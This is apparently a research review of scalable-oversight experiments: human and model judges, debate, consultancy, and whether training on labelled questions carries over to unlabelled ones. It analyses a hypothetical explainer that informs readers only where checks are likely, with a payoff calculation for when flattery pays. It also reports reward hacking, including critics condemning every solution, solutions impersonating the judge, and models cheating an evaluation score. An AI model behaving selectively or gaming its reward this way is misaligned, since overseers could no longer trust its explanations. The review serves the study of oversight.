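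In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, chatted with GPT-3.5, and could then change their answers. Half also read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for both possible answers. In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer. A separate group of ten did the research without any AI.

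| What people had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **First study** | |
| Nothing | 55% |
| A conversation with the model | 69% |
| A conversation, plus arguments for both answers | 73% |
| **Second study** | |
| GPT-4's answer and their own research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, suggested questions and their own research | 73% |
| Only their own research | 73% |
| **Accepting the model's answer every time (either study)** | **75%** |

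In the first study, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% across both groups, but they would have done slightly better by accepting the model's answer every time. A reward based on improvement over their starting accuracy would have favored text that mostly conveyed the model's answer.

The second study made careful checking easier by paying participants more and giving them plenty of time and access to the web. Still, the differences between the groups were not significant. After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. An answer usually contains several claims, and a person who confirms one may become surer of the conclusion without testing the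 claim that matters. The same pattern appeared in the later part of the study, when participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Experts reviewed the suggested questions that accompanied GPT-4's wrong answers and judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better guidance might have produced a better result. Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 of the others. Ten people are too few to conclude that seeing GPT-4's answer held the others back, especially since two more of the ten were among the worst.

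The first study contains some evidence that people can catch a model's mistakes in a subject they don't know. After 72 conversations, participants gave the right answer to a question the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, presumably because the participant worded the question differently or because its answers vary by chance. In another 40, participants noticed that the model contradicted itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. But looking for contradictions wouldn't expose a model whose mistaken view was consistent, or one that was good at lying.

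### Two-sided arguments and the reward

On questions where the model was wrong, people who read arguments for both answers were more accurate than people who hadn't read the counterarguments, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, but those who read both arguments had significantly worse Brier scores. The other group was more confident in the model, which was usually right. A reward based on the Brier score would therefore have trained the model to leave the counterarguments out.

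Whether counterarguments raise or lower a reward depends heavily on how often the model is right. In the entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted 74.0% of right answers and 58.0% of wrong ones after reading one-sided arguments. After two-sided arguments, they accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones. If these rates held as the AI's accuracy rose above 50%, the share of correct verdicts would change as follows.

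| Share of the AI's answers that are right | Arguments in favour only | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| 75% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| 90% | 70.8% | 66.2% |

The ranking reverses when the AI is right about 64% of the time. Above that, readers lose more by doubting right answers than they gain by rejecting wrong ones. The original differences were small and uncertain, and people might become less sceptical of a model they knew to be good. But the same problem would arise with any explanation that makes readers more cautious about right and wrong answers alike.

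Developers could correct for this by training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or by giving more weight to the wrong ones. Training on equal numbers teaches the model to help readers spot errors, rather than mostly to get readers to believe it, as the natural mix does. Both corrections require knowing which of the model's answers are wrong, so developers need the experts' answers to choose or weight the cases as well as to score the readers.

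### Readers who lack the text

Debate extends the use of two-sided arguments by having two models argue for opposing answers over several turns, each replying to the other, before a judge picks one. Some researchers also use debate to train models, but most of these experiments test models without such training. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Experimenters normally assign a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%.

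*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results on debate as mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested short debates on the QuALITY story questions and found that they didn't make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a text hidden from the judges, and debate produced better judgments than consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of setup with language models as debaters. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, both people and models, and selecting for more persuasive debaters improved the judgments further.

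In consultancy, by contrast, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so their accuracy fell as the consultants improved, according to Recchia and colleagues' account of Khan and colleagues' experiments. Judges are more easily misled by a persuasive case for a wrong answer when nobody argues against it.

In these experiments, readers lacked information rather than skill. A person who hasn't read a story can usually follow an argument about it, and each debater can supply passages that the other left out. But in a debate about a difficult proof or a surgical decision, the judge may have all the relevant facts and still be unable to tell which argument is sound.

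### Readers who lack the skill

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues examined the gap in skill by using weaker language models to judge stronger ones. When judges and debaters had the same information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judges answer on their own. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. In a 2026 study of tasks that included code and logic, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

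Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it chooses. This is closer to how people use AI systems, and it is a much harder baseline to beat. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who always agrees with it scores 90% under open consultancy, compared with 50% under the usual kind. In the debate version, one model argued for its chosen answer and another argued against it. Compared with open consultancy, judges in this debate did better when the chosen answer was wrong and worse when it was right, with no consistent advantage overall.

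Those tests used language models as judges, so they are weak evidence about people. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any such procedure had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. They also point out that readers may know or guess the model's own answer without being told. Someone judging whether a system is trustworthy, for example, will expect it to claim that it is.

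### People who begin with a false belief

Carro and colleagues' own experiment, published in October 2026, is among the more informative on human readers. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about and wrote pairs of true and false statements about each. They also recorded what people believed beforehand, because people who hold one false belief tend to hold related ones. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

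The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Their only advantage was what the model already knew, since they had no hidden text. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people each judged one pair of statements before and after reading. The table leaves out a version in which the final question differed from the one debated.

| What people read | Right before reading | Right after reading |
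|---|---|---|
| One model arguing for an assigned statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| A debate, before a discussion with two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The main result is that readers' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). But these readers happened to start below chance, so even if the debate had merely confused them into guessing at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%. The percentages imply that there were 92 readers, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68% for their final accuracy, so this group alone doesn't clearly do better than guessing.

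The other two groups that read debates strengthen the case. If the group sizes implied by the percentages are right, the three groups had 324 people in total, and their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A ten-point gain from a balanced start is hard to explain by chance or confusion. It is less certain that debate beats consultancy, because the consultancy group probably had only about 80 people, which makes the ten-point gap between its final accuracy and that of the combined debate groups about 1.6 standard errors.

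The experiment also lacked the experts who form the top layer of the sandwich. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves and acknowledge that no specialists checked them. This may not matter much for the existence of supersonic aircraft, but for a less familiar technology, a reader persuaded by a good argument could have lost a point because the answer key was wrong.

In the version missing from the table, people read a debate and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people who judged the statement they had read about. Carro and colleagues take the closeness of these figures as a sign that the correction spreads to related beliefs. However, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, and 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, so the correction may not have spread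 at all.

Among people who had read debates on the question they were judging, those who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. A debate can therefore be useful even if it helps only some of its readers, provided the others remain unsure. A reward would capture this benefit if it scored the probabilities readers assign instead of counting their right answers.

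Debate improved people's judgments, but it wasn't the best way to inform them. Carro and colleagues asked five commercial models to judge the same statements without reading anything, and the models were right between 85% and 93% of the time. People who were told one of these models' answers and believed it would have been right much more often than people who read a debate, 58.6% of whom were right. Debate would be more valuable if the models couldn't be trusted to answer honestly, which is the situation its inventors had in mind. Carro and colleagues tested a version of this by assigning a model to the false side of every debate.

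The results also give a reason not to replace human readers with off-the-shelf models. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite significant) and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. The commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debates had little room to raise their accuracy and could lower it. If developers had used Gemma as the simulated reader, they would have penalized the same debates that made people more accurate.

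### Small questions in place of one large judgment

Another approach is to break a difficult judgment into parts that a non-expert can handle. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried this with people who want a website built but can't write a professional specification. A user begins by requesting, for example, a recipe-sharing platform. The system divides the project into a tree of small decisions, and at each one asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also say he doesn't know or doesn't care. His choices change which questions come next, and at the end the system writes the specification.

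Zhou and colleagues used language models to write target specifications for 37 real websites. A specification's score was the share of the target's requirements that it met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the new method scored 0.55 and ordinary conversation scored 0.36, which is the 54% improvement reported in the paper. Ordinary conversation was a weak baseline, though, because Google's coding tool scored 0.46 from the initial request alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new method scored 0.62 and the coding tool scored 0.60.

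These figures come from simulated users. One language model played the user and another did the grading. The model playing the user had the target specification, so it had the right answer to every small question. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulation against real interactions, but real customers often find out what they want only after seeing something they don't want.

Even with real users, this would be a different kind of evidence, because the right answer here is the user's own wish, which he can often recognize when the question is small enough. A patient can likewise say whether she would accept a longer recovery for a lower risk of relapse, but not whether the surgeon's estimate of that risk is correct. Splitting the estimate into smaller pieces helps only if she can judge some of them.

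### Can the reader verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory that would explain much of this. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the AI's answer, and that whether it faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer matters much less.

Their main example is a maze. An AI claims that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, you can either trust it or solve the maze yourself. If it draws the path, you can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is far quicker than finding the path. By contrast, an AI might classify a film review as positive and highlight the words that led it to do so. Those words may be positive, but the review may still end by calling the film terrible, and you can't rule that out without reading the rest.

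Fok and Weld's standard for success is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. A weak AI can meet this standard if its answers are easy to verify. They imagine sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the AI's answer when it is right and rely on her own judgment the rest of the time.

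0.1 + 0.9 × 80% = 82%

Someone who is 50% accurate on their own would reach 55%. If people can't verify the answers, the benefit disappears because they can't tell which one in ten is right.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In all five tasks where they judged the explanation verifiable, the person and the AI together beat either alone. In the other 24, the pair beat both only three times, and in those three people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves and could see the results when they did. Without an independent measure of verifiability, it is easy to judge an explanation verifiable because it worked.

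Fok and Weld count Bowman and colleagues' experiment among the five successes, but the theory fits its story questions better than its exam questions. With the stories, people could ask for a quotation and find it in the text. Parrish and colleagues' debates used questions from the same collection, but Fok and Weld consider those arguments impossible to verify, and the judges gained nothing from them. On the exam questions, a person who doesn't know chemistry can't easily verify a claim about it by asking the same chatbot again. Accepting the model's answers to unfamiliar questions could account for nearly the whole gain on the exam.

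Recchia and colleagues' second study suggests that being able to check an answer is not enough. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The two options differed by one word, and a reader could look up both words in an online dictionary. Some questions were harder to check, and Recchia and colleagues didn't report results by how easy each question was to check. But if web research had generally let people verify GPT-4's answers, they should have clearly beaten its 75% accuracy. Participants may have checked the wrong claims, or stopped once they found something that agreed with the answer.

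Readers of Carro and colleagues' debates became more accurate without having any source to check, but they remained far less accurate than a model alone would have been. The debates are therefore not a counterexample by Fok and Weld's standard, which requires complementary performance. The improvement can still matter a great deal to someone who has no better source or can't trust a model's own answer.

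Fok and Weld's variation on the maze helps explain why a second argument might help. Suppose the maze has three exits, and the AI claims that one of them is the closest. Drawing the path to that exit doesn't verify the claim, because either of the others might be closer. If the AI draws the shortest path to each exit, you can compare them. Similarly, a case for one diagnosis can be accurate in every detail and still omit that another diagnosis fits better. Two-sided arguments make the comparison possible, but readers also need to be able to recognize a good argument. Weighing two surgeons' accounts of the same case is much harder than comparing the lengths of two lines on a page.

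Checking an explanation may also be able to confirm an answer but not refute it. A path that runs through a wall shows that the AI's explanation is wrong, but not that the maze has no solution. Likewise, a reader who finds a mistake in an argument for surgery hasn't learned that surgery is a bad idea. Recchia and colleagues told participants this in their instructions and tested whether they understood it before they began.

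If Fok and Weld are right, expert labels are least necessary where explanations work best. A reader who can follow a path through a maze confirms the right answer herself, so developers could reward the explanation by her verdict without asking an expert. They would still need some expert answers to check whether readers have really verified what they think they have, because the people Wen and colleagues paid to judge programs also thought they were checking them. Where readers can't verify an answer, every reward depends on the experts, and an explanation can earn it just by making readers trust a model that is usually right.

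## Does training on questions with answers carry over to questions without them?

Experts can label only the questions they can answer. To get useful explanations of harder questions, developers would have to train a model on questions with known answers, then rely on its explanations of the rest. This assumes that a model that has learned to inform readers about answered questions will also inform them about unanswered ones.

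### Two explainers that earn the same reward

Suppose training could produce either of two models. One informs its readers about every question. The other informs them only when someone is likely to check their judgments, and otherwise writes whatever readers will find convincing.

| | Informs readers everywhere | Informs readers only where checks are likely |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who are right on the training questions | 80% | 80% |
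| Average reward | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Readers who are right on questions without known answers | 80% | 50% |

These models earn the same reward because developers calculate it from readers' judgments on the training questions, where both models write the same explanations. The rewards would still be equal with more questions, more readers or a better scoring rule. The models differ only in the bottom row, which nobody can measure.

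The selective model may simply have learned to lead readers to the answer an expert would record, without any plan to deceive them. Wherever the experts are right, it gives the same explanations as an honest model. In 1880, such a model would have explained most of physics well, but it would also have argued persuasively for the aether, which physicists of the time wrongly accepted.

Developers could also create a selective model by accident, if they rewarded accuracy where they had labels and people's approval where they didn't. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on human verdicts led people to accept more wrong answers, which illustrates the danger of rewarding approval. The questions about passages were hard only for readers short of time. The experiment isn't evidence against rewarding readers' accuracy, because that reward would have penalized the model each time someone accepted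 a wrong answer.

Simplicity alone gives little reason to expect training to produce honesty rather than a habit of leading readers to what an expert would record. Informing readers on every question does seem simpler than informing them selectively, which also requires recognizing where checks are likely, so training might produce the general habit first. But leading readers to the expert's answer is simple too, and it also needs no guess about who will check.

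Another reply is that the model may be unable to tell which questions have labels. Suppose a flattering explanation gains 0.1 in approval when nobody checks the reader's judgment, and costs 0.4 in accuracy reward when somebody does. If *c* is the chance of a check, flattery pays only when

0.1(1 − *c*) > 0.4*c*

which means that *c* is below 20%. If developers check a quarter of the questions and the model can't tell which, it does better by informing its readers every time. If it can tell, it does better by flattering them on the other three-quarters. Telling is often easy. A multiple-choice question about chemistry almost certainly has an answer key, and a question about whether a new AI system has a hidden objective almost certainly doesn't.

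The experiments closest to this question mostly involve no human readers. They test whether models trained on easy problems can solve hard ones, whether strong models can learn from weak teachers, and whether training models to debate keeps their judges accurate.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) report the most encouraging result in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They compared how well models answered hard questions after being given easy examples, hard examples or none, and calculated what share of the hard examples' benefit the easy examples also provided.

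supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

For example, suppose a model gets 50% of college questions right with no examples, 60% after college examples and 58% after high-school examples. The high-school examples then recover 8 of the 10 points gained from college examples, or 80% of the gap.

With the open model Llama 2, the figure was usually between 70% and 100% across four collections of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Easy examples could even be the better choice if hard ones had more labelling errors, as on college science questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. So when reliable labels are scarce, it may make sense for developers to pay for labels on questions that people can answer confidently.

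"Hard" here mostly meant hard for people, judged by school grade, expert ratings or the number of reasoning steps. The models also made more mistakes on these questions, but all of them had known answers. Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to questions that are nearly impossible for people to label reliably, such as unsolved scientific ones. They also couldn't rule out that the models had memorized some of the test questions.

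The training used only about ten examples in a prompt, or 160 to adjust the model. Hase and colleagues think it drew out knowledge the model already had. This is promising for questions where the model knows something its readers don't, but less so for questions the model can't answer either. Transfer also weakened as the training and test questions got further apart in grade level. Examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, while third-grade examples recovered 57%.

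In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) transferred the ability to judge answers, rather than produce them, from easy problems to hard ones. They used competition mathematics problems that the dataset's makers had sorted into five levels of difficulty. They trained a grading model on labelled solutions to levels 1 to 3, then used it to score attempts at all levels, including 4 and 5. Reinforcement learning with this grader produced a better problem-solver than training on solutions or final answers from all five levels.

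This suggests that a simulated reader might remain useful on questions harder than those it learned from. But mathematics is a favourable case, because many steps in a level 5 solution resemble steps in a level 2 solution, so a grader that has learned to spot a bad algebraic step can use that skill again. A forecast of how a new law will affect employment, by contrast, may depend on judgments that never came up in the easier questions.

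The results are worse when "hard" means hard for the model. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of language models' results on six test sets. They estimated each question's difficulty from which models got it right, using a formula from educational testing that also accounts for each model's ability.

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*))

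A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty matches its ability, and a 12% chance if the question is two units harder. Kordi and colleagues sorted each test set into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training.

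Difficulty for models had little to do with difficulty for people. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. This may explain part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues, although the two teams also trained their models differently. Both kinds of difficulty matter for explanations. When a question is hard for the reader but easy for the model, the model mainly has to pass on information it already has. When the question is hard for the model too, a good explanation has to convey the right amount of doubt. The findings of Kordi and colleagues suggest that training on much easier questions may prepare a model poorly for this.

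Unanswered questions also tend to differ from answered ones in form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared transfer to more complex problems with transfer to new representations. Nearly every method of training only on simpler planning problems improved performance on more complex ones. When the procedure stayed the same but the representation changed, transfer was close to zero or negative. Training on four-option exam questions might therefore carry over poorly to open-ended questions, even in the same subject. Band and colleagues' training on trivia improved calibration in other subjects, but Hase and Potts found that honest accounts of one kind of cue did not carry over to cues against an answer.

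A model can also earn its reward with explanations that don't support its answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with few examples, wrong labels, and rewards that needed no labels. Some models quickly reached a high training reward by memorizing, and gave correct answers after reasoning that didn't lead to them. Their performance on new problems didn't improve. Training the models on explicit reasoning before reinforcement learning restored transfer to new problems. A reader who sees a correct answer after irrelevant reasoning will usually still judge it correctly, so this problem could go undetected during training with a reader-accuracy reward.

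### Weak teachers and strong students

Developers could instead have people label the hard questions as well as they can, and hope that the model becomes more accurate than its imperfect labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by having small models label data for larger ones. The larger models usually did better than the small models, but worse than they would have with correct labels. The questions in these experiments were hard for the small models, but the researchers had the right answers.

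A chess experiment in an appendix had a less hopeful result. The researchers trained models with correct solutions only to puzzles that were easy for human players, and the models became good at easy puzzles but underperformed on hard ones. As with the mathematics problems, how hard a puzzle is rated for people may not reflect how hard it is for a model.

Researchers often report the fraction of the gap between the weak teacher and the fully trained student that a method closes, where 0 means no improvement on the teacher and 1 means the student's full ability. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days and reached 0.97. If the teacher scored 60% and the student could reach 80% with correct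 labels, these results would mean scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

The copies of Claude tested their ideas on an evaluation server, so they relied on known answers to find a method, even though the student was trained without them. Anthropic reports that the copies also found unexpected ways to cheat on the score, and says such automated research is practical for problems whose outcomes can be graded. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains then vanished in production. A method that recovers nearly everything on one pair of models may therefore recover very little on another, and on questions without answers nobody could tell which had happened.

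Small models also make different mistakes from people. A student can avoid repeating its teacher's errors if they look random relative to what it has already learned. If the labels contain a popular misconception, the text the student learned from probably contains it too, so the student is more likely to repeat it.

### Training models to debate

Debate is another way to train on hard questions without an answer key, because the judge's verdict serves as the reward. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to argue about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo adjusted to imitate human judges, saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate.

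Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a consultant didn't raise it. But the judge did nearly as well as with debate when it read two consultants' cases for opposing answers side by side, so most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from reading both sides rather than from the rebuttals.

These questions were hard only for the judge, because it couldn't see the story. Arnesen and colleagues also used the answer key to choose the two positions, so one debater always defended the right answer. On a question nobody has answered, both debaters could be wrong.

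Two experiments from 2026 removed the hidden text and had a model write its own solution to a mathematics problem. A second copy of the model then criticized the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) found that the solutions improved more with a critic than without one, at least with the weaker of two judges. But the judge became less reliable, because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer version, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The published results come from one training run per method.

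A misled judge may be acceptable if the solutions still improve and people will only ever use them. But if the criticism is meant to inform the reader, better solutions don't make up for the judge being misled.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used harder problems and stronger models. They limited the critic to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Their judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems alone. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

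| What determined the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, after reading only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. Without a critic, the model learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Stable accuracy is valuable on questions without answers because developers couldn't see when accuracy had started to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

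In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, because correct answers won more often. This shows that the reward can remove bad behaviour that appears on the training questions. A selective explainer behaves well on those questions, so the reward has no bad behaviour to remove.

Another of their tests came close to a reader-accuracy reward. They used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify the solutions correctly itself. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy. As with the Reddit posts, getting the answer right was much easier than getting a reader to accept it. On a question without an answer key, developers couldn't tell whether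 the judge was too hard to persuade or was right to reject the critic's argument.

The problems in both experiments were challenging for the judge, but they had known answers. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to subjects where nobody can verify the answer. They expect judges to find it harder there to tell good reasoning from arguments that merely sound plausible.

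More rounds of debate may help a weak judge. When Kenton and colleagues prevented their judge from reasoning at length, adding a rebuttal kept its verdicts more accurate. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) approximated training by generating many attempts and choosing those that did best with the judge. They also found that extra rounds made the judge harder to exploit. But improving the solutions and the critic together worked no better, within the margin of error, than improving the solutions against a fixed critic.

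The judge's prior beliefs also matter. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with either a true or a false general belief about a topic. After reading debates, the copies with true beliefs became slightly more accurate (from 91.4% to 93.4%), while those with false beliefs became less accurate (from 13.1% to 8.1%). Other models corrected some of their false beliefs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 20.2%. If a judge shares the misconceptions of its time, training on its verdicts could reinforce them.

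### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate relies on the honest debater being able to point out the flaw in a false argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes, who studied debates between people, described obfuscated arguments, which have so many steps that neither debater can find the false one, even if the honest debater has good reason to believe there is one.

A dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. Quick tests can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges and argues in 100 steps, each stating that one range contains no factor. Exactly one step is false. If an opponent could always find the false step quickly, he could factor the number by repeatedly dividing that step's range into smaller ones, and nobody knows a fast way to factor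 such numbers on an ordinary computer. If he picks a step at random, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one.

He could show the judge the quick test instead, but many questions have no such shortcut. Training rewards obfuscation if judges accept long arguments in which nobody finds a mistake, but if they reject all such arguments, honest debaters lose whenever the truth takes many steps to explain.

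Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover can challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on smaller and smaller claims until it reaches one a judge can check.

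In the example, the estimator would give each range a 1% chance of containing the smaller factor. These chances add up to 100%, so the claim that no range contains it must be false. To show that the estimates are wrong, the prover would have to know more about where the factor is, which is as hard for her as for the estimator.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the honest side can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The main condition is that a true claim must have a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities of its parts. The argument from 100 ranges is not stable, because lowering each range's probability from 1% to zero changes the conclusion from "certainly not prime" to "certainly prime". Even if the number were prime, an honest prover would need a different argument. Judges must also be right about the smallest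 claims, and training must find the strategies the proof describes.

It is unclear how many important questions meet the condition. A diagnosis that rests on several independent signs probably does, because one misread sign won't overturn it, but a safety argument that fails if any one of 100 components is faulty probably doesn't. Training may also fail in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the procedure with language models and reinforcement learning, matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, and still report misaligned incentives. They used long texts with checkable answers, so a lack of answers did not cause the failure.

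### When the experts fall behind

All these experiments needed someone to supply the right answers, and experts are becoming less able to do that. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts correctly answer about 90% of the MMLU exam questions and at most 72% of a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. An expert who is right 90% of the time can correct a weaker model, but may mislead one that is right more often than that.

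Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the expert and the model make their mistakes independently.

| Model's accuracy | How often the expert and the model disagree | Expert is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 79% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 97% | 12% | 22% |

With the 97% model, the expert's label is wrong in nearly four out of five disagreements. When the label is wrong, an explanation that leads readers to the model's correct answer loses reward, so training pulls the model's accuracy back toward the expert's.

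Reliable answers may already be scarce in parts of physics and mathematics. In a study by Ansari and colleagues, physicists looked at a model's answers that had been marked wrong on public tests and judged the model to be at fault in very few cases. An AI-assisted review of FrontierMath found far more errors than the benchmark's expert reviewers had.

Experts can therefore keep supplying right answers for a while longer with help from AI. But once an expert needs a model's explanation to decide whether an answer is right, she is relying on it just as the readers in training do. If the assisting model learned from the same text as the model in training, both may make the same mistake, and she will then mark a wrong answer as right.

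Labels based on observed outcomes are more dependable. A biopsy result or an election outcome doesn't become less reliable when a model is more accurate than the doctor or the forecaster, and neither does a proof that a computer has checked line by line.

### Tests that are still possible

Developers can withhold hard questions whose answers they know, train the model on easier ones, and see whether its explanations help readers judge the hard ones correctly. Hase and colleagues recommend test questions that are private or that date from after the model's training data. To catch a model that explains well only when its answers can be checked, the questions should also look as though nobody could check the answers. Unpublished laboratory results would work, because the scientists know what happened but the model has no sign that anyone does.

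A crude form of selectiveness would be easy to detect this way. If readers are normally right 80% of the time but only 50% of the time when the model expects no check, 30 such questions with one reader each would show a gap of about four standard errors. If a subtler model misled readers this badly on only one unchecked question in 20, their accuracy would fall to 78.5%, and developers would need about 2,800 questions to see a gap of even two standard errors.

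Nobody yet has the answers to forecasting questions, but a model can usually identify them as questions whose answers will be checked. Questions whose answers turn up unexpectedly would make a stricter test. For example, a court case might make a company's private records public, or an autopsy might settle a diagnosis that doctors had disputed. Such cases are rare and atypical, so they are better for finding failures than for estimating how often failures occur.

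Newly proved theorems allow a similar test in mathematics. Before a proof exists, readers could study an explanation and estimate whether a conjecture is true. Once someone finds a proof and writes it in a formal language, a computer can check it, so the label doesn't depend on an expert's ability to follow the argument. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question the readers saw.

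Mathematicians probably settle the easier conjectures first, which creates the same problem as early answers in forecasting. They also tend to publish conjectures they believe, so an explainer that argued for every conjecture might score well without understanding any of them. Developers could reduce this problem by asking about smaller claims within a proof attempt, using a mix of true and false claims that look equally plausible beforehand.

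Finally, developers can check their tests by deliberately training a model to inform readers only about questions with some recognizable feature, then giving it to a separate team that doesn't know the feature. If the team misses the planted flaw, its failure to find one in an ordinary model would be weak evidence that the model's explanations can be trusted where nobody knows the answer. Kenton and colleagues' instruction to give wrong answers was a mild version of this check, and they leave misbehaviour that a model has learned in training to future work.
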